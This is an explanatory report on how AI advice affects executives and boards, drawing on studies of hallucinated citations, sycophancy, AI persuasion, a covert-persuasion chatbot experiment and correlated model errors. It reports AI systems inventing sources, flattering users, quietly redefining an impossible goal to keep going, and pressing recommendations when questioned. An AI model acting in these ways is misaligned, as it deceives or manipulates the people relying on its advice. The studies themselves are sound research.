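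Invented facts of this kind got into a 2025 report by Deloitte's Australian firm. Australia's employment department had paid A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that penalizes welfare recipients for missing their obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a professor there with a book that didn't exist. The Associated Press reported that October that it also contained references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed.

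They may well have been sound, but a reader checking them would have started with the citations. The firm and its client both missed the errors. Rudge, an outsider who knew the literature, was able to catch them because the government had published the report. A diligence report on an acquisition is confidential, so an outsider like Rudge would not see it.

Polished writing makes this kind of checking less likely. In a 2023 experiment described by Allen and McDonald, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. On a business case chosen to be too hard for the model, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation, yet evaluators gave their write-ups higher marks. Today's models would probably solve that case, but they will have their own limits, and users may not notice where those are.

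### From the tests to a real board

In nearly all these tests, someone had already gathered the relevant facts. For example, GPT-5 had written a standard summary of each Kickstarter project from its full page. In a company, management chooses which facts to provide. Stadler and Reeves (2025) similarly say in *When AI Gets a Board Seat* that executives face shifting problems with data that is often insufficient or wrong. Some of the most important information may not be in any file. A director may know from a private conversation why a founder is really selling, and may not be free to type that into a chatbot.

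The other large difference is that boards get slower and less complete feedback on their decisions. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, but an acquisition can take years to succeed or fail, and the company never learns what would have happened without it. Metaculus compared its teams on 99 questions in spring and couldn't say with confidence which was better. A board that makes four large decisions a year would need about 25 years to reach 99, and by then its models and directors would have changed.

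Backers decide how much a crowdfunding project raises, but the result of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer merges two workforces, keeps the good engineers and responds when a rival cuts prices. Csaszar and colleagues say their test doesn't cover acquisitions, because the forecaster has to predict the buyer's own performance as well as the market's.

The simulations and the venture tournament used models that are now about a year old or older, and AI forecasters went from clearly behind humans to roughly level with them in about that time. Current models are therefore probably better at prediction than the tournament shows. It is less safe to assume that they are better strategists, because stronger models did worse than weaker ones in the battery simulation and newer models have not improved on TASTE.

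Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if we make strategy verifiable, but not by having a chief executive ask a model for the company's next move. Parts of a board decision are already verifiable. Before voting on whether to buy Binh Valve, the board of Harrow Pumps could ask whether the regulator will approve the deal by June, whether Binh's big customer will renew, and whether first-year sales will reach the plan. The forecasting results are relevant to questions like these, and a good AI forecaster with access to the contracts might well answer them more accurately than the board. No test so far has measured whether AI would also give better advice on whether to buy Binh at all.

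## Does AI advice make executives overconfident or easier to persuade?

Advice can make people more confident without making them more likely to be right. In the Harrow Pumps example, the chief executive discusses the Binh Valve deal with a chatbot for two weeks before the board sees it. Her judgment could go wrong in four ways during that time.

Automation bias might lead her to accept a claim she would have questioned from a colleague, such as that Binh's contracts contain nothing unusual. If the chatbot is sycophantic, it might give her mostly reasons to buy because her questions show that she wants to. A long, well-organized answer full of figures could make her feel that she understands the Vietnamese valve market, even if the answer is balanced. And someone with a stake in the deal, such as a bank that earns a fee if it closes, might have set up the system to persuade her.

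Checking the facts helps most against automation bias. It does little against sycophancy, since every reason in a one-sided list can be true. All four problems get worse when an executive uses the AI alone. In a meeting, the finance chief might look doubtful or ask where a number came from, but a chief executive working alone has only the AI's answers to go on.

### The Nvidia experiment

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in Harvard Business Review, describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and each made a private forecast of the price a month later. They were then randomly assigned either to discuss the share in small groups without AI or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second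 forecast.

The two groups started with similar expectations. In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while discussion had made the other group more accurate. The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can know next month's share price to the cent. ChatGPT users became more likely to give decimals, and the discussion groups became less likely.

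Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extended the past trend, that its detailed answers carried too much authority, and that it lacked the wariness a person feels looking at a very steep chart. In the groups, people may also have held back because they didn't want to look naive. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models extend trends too far. They put too much weight on a share's recent performance, and their forecasts were optimistic compared with both past and later returns. Nvidia's share price had been rising steeply, so a model with that bias would have pushed people's forecasts up. Some of the harm therefore probably came from the advice itself, and even a more skeptical user would have started from a bad forecast.

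The study covered one share over one month, and ChatGPT had no current market data. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the same optimism would have looked like good judgment. Three hundred forecasts of one share are also much weaker evidence than forecasts of 300 different shares. The decimals in the forecasts may reflect copying from ChatGPT as much as confidence, because chatbots readily give prices to the cent.

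The experiment also compared people using a chatbot alone with people talking in groups without one, and the groups did better. This is the right comparison for a chief executive deciding whether to open a chatbot or call two colleagues. But the experiment had no group that simply thought again, and none that used ChatGPT and then talked, a combination the researchers recommend and a board would want to know about.

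### Fewer people say "I don't know"

AI answers seem to make people much less willing to say they don't know. At a board meeting, saying so can lead to a delayed vote or another visit to the factory. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six hard questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that they could see what people do with AI answers that don't help.

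In one experiment, some of the 812 participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI slightly less often and were right more often, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, 41 percent of responses without AI were "I don't know", compared with 8 percent with AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was just as strong. Many directors receive AI advice this way, as a summary at the top of the board papers.

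A film quiz with ten cents at stake is very different from a decision about an acquisition. Newer models answered many of the questions correctly, though all three that the researchers checked got the hardest one wrong. The participants had some reason to trust a tool that is usually right, and nobody had told them that this one would be wrong. But an executive is in the same position whenever a generally good model makes a mistake, because nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong.

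How people use the tool also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people took a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip with a model that researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. The people who relied on it most copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. They also accepted false statements they had hesitated over. Directors who have long board papers and little time to read them have good reason to work the same way.

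### Advice that agrees

Current models differ in how readily they go along with a bad premise. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) put flawed instructions into three business scenarios. One defined "broad market adoption" of a product worldwide as 100 users in the first month. Another required a company to move half of its bottle customers to tubes while selling just as many bottles. In the third, a manager wanted an invented explanation for an incident in order to meet a customer's deadline.

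Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected to all three, and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat went along with all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted the 100 users but refused to invent an explanation. Gemini also rejected the impossible sales target, while GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but redefined the goal so it could continue. Each kind of flaw was tested with only one scenario, so the results are closer to a demonstration than a ranking of the models. Still, three of the four accepted the 100 users, which was the mildest flaw. That matters because executives often set targets that don't fit their own strategy, though they seldom ask for a fabricated report.

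A flattering adviser can mislead even a perfectly logical listener, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically. Suppose someone has seen some evidence, d₀, and favors a hypothesis, h\*. When a new example, d₁, arrives, Bayes' rule tells them to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the example, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to one. If the examples come from the real world, repeating this leads toward the truth. A sycophantic adviser instead draws examples from p(d | h\*), meaning the examples that would turn up if the favored hypothesis were true. The average belief across many such people then stays where it began:

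E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

So the group learns nothing, but each member keeps seeing examples that fit their own favorite and grows surer of it. This can happen even to people who aren't vain or biased, if they assume the adviser picked the examples neutrally.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number game. Players saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and received further sequences from an AI. The rule was that all the numbers were even. A player who guessed "goes up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Among players who used ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who received random even numbers. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised players' confidence about as much as a version instructed to be sycophantic. An executive who asks a chatbot for examples of successful supplier takeovers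 is in much the same position, because the examples may fit the belief that such takeovers work without testing it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a larger experiment. It gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn at random from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting share prices and sharing money. People first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision with or without chatting with an AI first. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the AI than if they didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected the AI to push people apart.

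People seem to have taken in the facts and discounted the flattery. On tasks with a right answer, the AI made them somewhat more accurate. When the researchers made the AI much more sycophantic, people who leaned opposite ways converged less, but they didn't move further apart than people without AI. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

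The findings of the two experiments can both be true. In the number game, the AI gave only examples that matched the player's guess, while the AI in the larger study also gave people facts and objections they had missed. Which kind of response a chief executive gets depends a good deal on what she asks. Participants in both studies had no history with the question, whereas she may have spent a year on the deal and told investors about it.

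Confidence also rose in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, including on tasks without a right answer. Rising confidence is the more consistent finding, so executives' certainty in meetings may be a bigger risk than more extreme decisions. A chief executive who is sure of herself may consult fewer people and answer their questions less patiently.

Personal disputes look more dangerous. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people on conflicts with others, including real ones that participants recalled and discussed with an AI over eight rounds. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted it more. The studies compared it with an AI that did not flatter, so they don't show whether people would have done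 better with no AI. But a chief executive in a dispute with a business partner, as Krafton's was when he consulted ChatGPT, is more like these participants than like someone guessing a number rule.

Sycophantic AI advice may also gradually make executives less inclined to call a blunt colleague. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and the same could happen to executives.

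### When the model argues back

A model can also defend its own first answer instead of the user's. Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade anyone, but when the consultants questioned its recommendation, it produced more statistics to support it. If they kept questioning it, GPT-4 apologized and flattered them but kept the recommendation. With further questions, it used a still wider range of appeals, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

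Downes, a critic of the study, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, the chatbot was not wrong to defend its recommendation. These objections are fair, but the study still suggests that asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor check, because the reply comes from the same source as the original answer. Looking at the company's accounts would be a better check.

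Deliberate persuasion has a stronger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. After coaching based on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, increasing the average gift from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

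The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human speed and length. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. This is a concern for executives because busy people also want long, fact-filled answers from a research tool.

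### Why slow persuasion hardly worked

In another study, eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed people's views much less than one openly persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For some users, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

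Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When the chatbot did bring it up, it wrote a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But even people who saw the message changed their views much less than those in the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up weren't persuaded any more than the rest.

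The effect may also have faded. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, it was about three times the overall figure, though the researchers looked at this group only afterward. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

People also noticed the covert attempt to some degree. They rated that chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Open disclosure may also weaken persuasion, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested a chatbot whose claims were mostly accurate.

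### From voters and donors to directors

Much of what protected the people in the covert experiment would not protect a chief executive considering an acquisition. She brings up the deal herself, night after night, and wants long answers. She may have to decide within days, before any effect wears off, and a signed deal would still bind the company after her enthusiasm faded.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to her situation. Before the main experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well when the user has come to discuss that subject.

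Expertise should help directors resist AI persuasion, but there is little evidence on how much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't show how much either could persuade a real expert. A former factory manager on Harrow's board may be quite easy to mislead about Vietnamese contract law, even if he or she is very hard to mislead about valves.

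Neither persuasion study let people discuss the question afterward with others who had heard different arguments, as boards are meant to do. The results from the Nvidia groups suggest that discussion would help, but only if at least some directors are still undecided and the chief executive raises the question while she can still change her mind. Directors also have much more money and reputation at stake than survey participants. Judging by the film quiz, higher stakes would make them somewhat more careful but not immune.

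### Telling the AI to disagree

A user who worries about flattery can tell the AI to argue the other side, as some directors already do with every deal. AI has an advantage in this role because, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes, people who have to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for positions they don't hold. The paper also describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate joined groups predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under the right conditions they made better decisions. Those tasks had answers the researchers could check.

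Disagreement can also persuade people when it shouldn't. In the open conversation about basic income, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. It shifted the views of both supporters and opponents, who can't all have been wrong. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), AI counterarguments reversed some people's judgments on moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. Reversals were more common when people found the question hard or felt unsure, and the largest board decisions tend to be hard. A chief executive who asks an AI for the case against buying Binh could drop a good deal because the objections were fluent.

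Some errors also persist with better prompts. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of Green's research for a Princeton seminar series, reports that careful prompting only modestly reduced the models' tendency to extrapolate from past returns, although the models could explain the bias when asked.

In the number game, neutral evidence helped players more than dissent did. When the AI chose sequences that contradicted the player's guess, 14.1 percent of players found the rule, more than twice the share with ordinary GPT-5.1. With random sequences, the share roughly doubled again, perhaps because a contradiction shows only that one guess is wrong, while a varied sample also gives some idea of what the rule might be. Harrow's chief executive could ask the chatbot for every acquisition of a Vietnamese parts supplier in the past ten years, with the results, before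 telling it which way she is leaning.

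## Does shared AI advice make boards and companies think alike?

A director who sees the deal differently might save Harrow's chief executive from a flattering chatbot, but that protection weakens if the directors have all asked similar chatbots and received similar answers. Directors who think alike miss the same problems, so nobody raises them. When competing companies think alike, they make the same mistake at the same time, which hurts shared suppliers and investors who own shares in all of them. Either can happen without the other. For example, Harrow's directors could argue fiercely over which of three companies to buy, even though the same model had suggested those three to every pump maker.

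### Five directors and one model

Suppose five directors vote on a proposal, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four directors are right. So the board is right 83.7 percent of the time, although no director is right more than 70 percent of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which holds that if voters judge independently and better than chance, the majority of a larger group is right more often.

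If all five directors copy one model that is right 70 percent of the time, the board is also right 70 percent of the time. Their judgments are perfectly correlated, so they are all right or all wrong together. The model must be right more than 83.7 percent of the time to outperform the five independent directors. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would improve every director's judgment but make the board right less often.

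On a five-member board, three directors copying the same AI model are enough to remove the benefit of a majority vote. If two directors copy a model that is right 70 percent of the time, and the other three decide independently with the same accuracy, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If three copy it, they always form the majority, so the board is right only 70 percent of the time.

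Real directors are not independent either. They read the same papers from management, and many have had similar careers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how much information a group of *k* voters really has when their errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five directors whose votes have a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to 2.5 independent votes. The 83.7 percent figure is therefore a ceiling for the board, and a model that scores lower than that could still beat an actual board.

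But boards discuss proposals before they vote, and one well-informed director can persuade the other four. If each of Harrow's five directors independently has a one in four chance of noticing that Binh's biggest customer can cancel, the chance that at least one notices is 76 percent. If all five read only the same AI summary, and it has a one in four chance of including this fact, the board's chance is 25 percent. Independence probably matters more in the discussion than in the vote.

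### The same fashionable answers

The best-known evidence of uniform strategy advice comes from Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, which Harvard Business Review published in March. They asked models to choose one side of seven common dilemmas:

- Look for new markets, or get more out of the existing business.
- Centralize authority, or decentralize it.
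- Put short-term results first, or long-term ones.
- Compete with rivals, or collaborate with them.
- Innovate radically, or in small steps.
- Differentiate the product, or sell a standard one at low cost, which the article calls commoditization.
- Automate work, or use technology to augment the workers.

The seven systems were ChatGPT, GPT-5 (accessed directly rather than through the ChatGPT app), Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. The researchers plotted each system's average answer over 50 runs. On most dilemmas, the averages clustered tightly on one side. Nearly all the systems favored differentiation, augmentation and the long term, and they differed much only on the choice between new markets and the existing business. Romasanta and colleagues call this tendency to recommend whatever sounds modern "trendslop".

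They then tested whether better prompts would help, using only ChatGPT-5. In more than 15,000 trials, they reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward. For differentiation and augmentation, no change to the prompt cut the share of fashionable answers by even 2 percent. Answers to the other five dilemmas shifted by 22 percent on average, sometimes toward the fashionable option and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from reversing the options, which made the usual answer 19 percent less likely.

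Another 15,000 or more trials varied the company, from tech startups to banks and nonprofits, and how much detail the prompt gave about it. This context shifted the answers by 11 percent on average, again in both directions, so the order of the two options may well have mattered more than which company the question was about. When the model did not have to choose one option, it often recommended both. For example, it advised companies to be the cheapest and the most distinctive at once, which many strategy scholars think is likely to leave a company failing at both.

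*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the study as testing seven models across 15,000 simulations. This makes the evidence on rewording look broader than it is, because all the large sets of trials used one model.

The article also treats an even split as a neutral adviser's answer, which is questionable because a sensible person who knows nothing about a company might well tell it to think long term every time. "Commoditization" is an unappealing name for what strategists usually call cost leadership, the approach that the article credits for the success of Walmart and Costco. If the prompts used the word, some of the aversion may be to the word rather than the strategy. The more worrying result is that detailed company descriptions changed the advice so little, but the article doesn't show which companies should have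 received the unfashionable answer or report how human managers or consultants would have answered.

A model can also recommend one thing in a one-line dilemma and do another when it manages a budget. In Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, GPT-5 and similar models invested too little in the new technology and relied on the old one. The models behaved alike in both tests, but their short-term focus in the simulation was nearly the opposite of the long-term thinking they favored in the dilemmas.

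Dai and colleagues cite a related study, *AI strategy under institutional pressure* (Timo Stoeber and five colleagues, Journal of Business Research, 2026), as finding that language models tend toward strategic conformity. A seminar announcement from the Norwegian School of Economics, *AI-Driven Analyses of Entrepreneurship Research Methods and Institutional Pressures*, describes what seems to be an earlier stage of the same project. The project put ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and other models under three kinds of pressure that sociologists use to explain why organizations come to resemble each other: demands from authorities (coercive), the example of peers (mimetic) and professional norms (normative). It studied responses ranging from going along with the pressure to manipulating its source. This tests conformity more directly than the seven dilemmas do, because it varies the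 reason to conform.

Models' advice varies more when it has to include specific numbers. In Dai and colleagues' test, the five models moved from 6 to 21 percent of resources at the company that was short of cash, and from 3 to 22 percent at the one where a unit's market had shrunk. Each model ran only once, so some of the spread is chance, but a board that consulted two of them would still have had different figures to debate.

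### How alike are different models?

Even when Harrow's directors use different chatbots, the advice they get is independent only if the models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. When both models were wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The same was true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

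*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the models chose the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Kohli applied the effective-votes formula to judgments by nine models from seven developers about how one short text related to another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators also shared errors in this test, but much less, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same measure across three sets of questions.

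A lower correlation doesn't always buy much. The chance that two advisers are both wrong depends on their own error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, as well as the correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, both are wrong 4 percent of the time when their errors are independent, 8.2 percent when the correlation is 0.26, and 9.8 percent when it is 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report these correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which tested 15 freely downloadable models on true and false claims. They read the models' verdicts from internal activity rather than written answers. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family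 pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs, and it was slightly higher with another way of reading the verdicts.

All these tests had right answers, which strategy questions often lack. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined responses to open-ended requests from more than 70 models, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models to the same request scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, while texts picked at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

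Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the effect. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they score high on similarity even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the level that the original paper treated as convergence. The original paper's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In the critics' test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the metaphors still used the river, but the rest varied widely, and changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse.

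Neither paper compares the models with people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did so for creative tasks and found that models' responses were much more alike than people's. Strategy questions are more open-ended than a legal quiz but less so than writing a metaphor, and the evidence from both kinds of task suggests that directors who use different chatbots get less varied advice than it seems.

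### When competitors share an adviser

Suppose ten companies each face a similar decision, such as whether to build a factory before demand is certain, and each gets it wrong 20 percent of the time. On average two of the ten will be wrong. What changes with a shared adviser is how the mistakes bunch together:

| | Average number wrong | Five or more wrong together | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
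| Ten independent companies, each wrong 20% of the time | 2 | 3.3% | About 1 in 10 million |
| All follow one adviser that is wrong 20% of the time | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| All follow a better adviser that is wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The better, shared adviser halves the average number of mistakes but triples the chance that half the industry fails together. To avoid raising that chance, it could be wrong at most 3.3 percent of the time. Each board would reasonably choose the shared adviser, but a bank that lends to all ten companies, or a town where three of them are the main employers, might prefer that the companies use independent ones.

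When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, the result is called algorithmic monoculture. The main theoretical work on it is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). People had already worried that a shared algorithm might fail everywhere at once under unusual conditions, as one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. The paper showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

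In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluators or an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second must take the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluators would have judged the candidates independently and might have picked a good one whom the algorithm underrated.

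The firms may adopt the algorithm anyway. Each firm gains from choosing more accurately, and neither considers the harm to its rival, which then finds that better candidates have already been hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though both would do better if neither used it. A nearly perfect algorithm would still do better than the evaluators, even if both firms used it.

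Acquisitions are similar to hiring in this respect. If Harrow and a rival both ask the same AI system to rank thirty suppliers as acquisition targets, whichever buys second has to choose from what is left on the shared list, when a separate ranking might have given it its first choice. Acquisitions also involve bidding, which the hiring model leaves out, so two buyers with the same list might push up the price of the same company.

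Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real resumes and job descriptions. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if firms had chosen interviewees at random. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of using models, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Still, a sound but unfashionable supplier could be shut out in the same way if every buyer's model ranked it low.

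If shared AI advice led many companies to reject the same supplier, that supplier would become cheap, and a company that judged it differently could profit. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work by Raghavan in which a firm can do better by using a different model from its competitors than by using the most accurate one. Competition may therefore limit uniformity if boards know what advice their rivals are getting, but they usually don't.

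The expected losses may be modest, too. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared or selfish advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. Its welfare result also does not rule out many firms failing at once, since an industry can do well on average and still have a very bad year.

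### Consultants, business schools and private data

Companies followed fashions long before chatbots. Consultants sell similar ideas to competing clients, and executives who took the same business school courses bring the same frameworks to different boards. Rogelberg makes this point by drawing on *The Big Con*, in which the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consultants often provide little more than an impression of value. On this view, trendslop, or AI advice that follows fashion, is a new form of an old problem. Romasanta and colleagues partly agree, comparing the models to newly graduated MBAs who repeat what is popular.

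This is a good reason to doubt that boards used to be original, but AI could still make them more or less alike. A company of Harrow's size might never have hired a leading strategy firm, but its directors can all afford a chatbot. Consulting fashions also spread client by client, whereas an update to a popular model can change the advice in thousands of companies within days. On the other hand, a director can ask a chatbot for the best case for the unfashionable option and get it in a minute. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to give consultants and models the same cases and compare how much their recommendations vary.

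Companies also hold different data. Harrow knows its own costs, its customers' complaints and which of its engineers are about to retire, and a model with this information should not give Harrow the same advice as its rival. This is probably the best reason to expect less convergence than the seven dilemmas suggest, because those trials described types of company rather than supplying a real company's files. But private data changes the facts a model works with more than how it weighs them. A model could still advise two companies with different accounts to differentiate, citing each company's own figures.

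How companies use shared advice may matter as much as whether they share it. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms over 400 rounds, each with 48 yes-or-no decisions to make. The value of one decision depended on others, just as a low price makes more sense for a firm with low production costs. Firms first tried changing one decision at a time, and learned from others only when that stopped helping. Some copied the most successful firm they could see. Others chose from a shared list of practices common among leading firms, after checking which would suit their own situation. Copying reduced the industry's diversity by 0.140 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.060 for choosing from the list.

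Halfway through the simulation, the researchers changed which decisions worked best. Even when they changed everything, fewer than one in twelve of the shared practices lost support, because firms kept using what had worked before. A language model trained on years of business writing could easily recommend such outdated practices too. The more diverse industries still finished ahead in every version of the simulation, although the disruption often hurt them more. The simulation included no AI, so it shows how common advice could narrow an industry but doesn't establish that chatbots do this.

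### Have real corporate strategies converged?

No study appears to have directly measured whether AI advice has made the strategies of real companies more alike, let alone shown that it has. The evidence consists of models' answers, simulations and experiments on other tasks. In one of those experiments, by Doshi and Hauser (2024, cited by Almirall and Tucci), writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that were more alike, though readers judged them more creative. This result may not carry over to corporate strategy, which has to account for competitors and budgets and win board approval. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* considers an industry where every rival delegates its strategy to an AI agent, but only as a hypothetical.

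Usage records don't show whether shared AI advice makes companies think alike. Chatterji and colleagues could see how organizations used ChatGPT, but left the link to company performance for future work. They also found that the first US public companies to adopt it were larger, more highly valued and more dependent on assets such as software and brands. These companies may already have had similar strategies, so simply comparing adopters with other companies would be misleading.

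A convincing study would track what companies do, such as which markets they enter and which firms they buy, before and after their executives start using AI. It would also have to account for shared circumstances that lead companies to make similar choices. For example, many companies have announced AI plans since 2023, which would look like convergence even if none of their directors had asked a chatbot for advice. Strategies take years to show, and most boards have only recently started using these tools, so the lack of evidence so far is a poor guide to whether convergence has begun.

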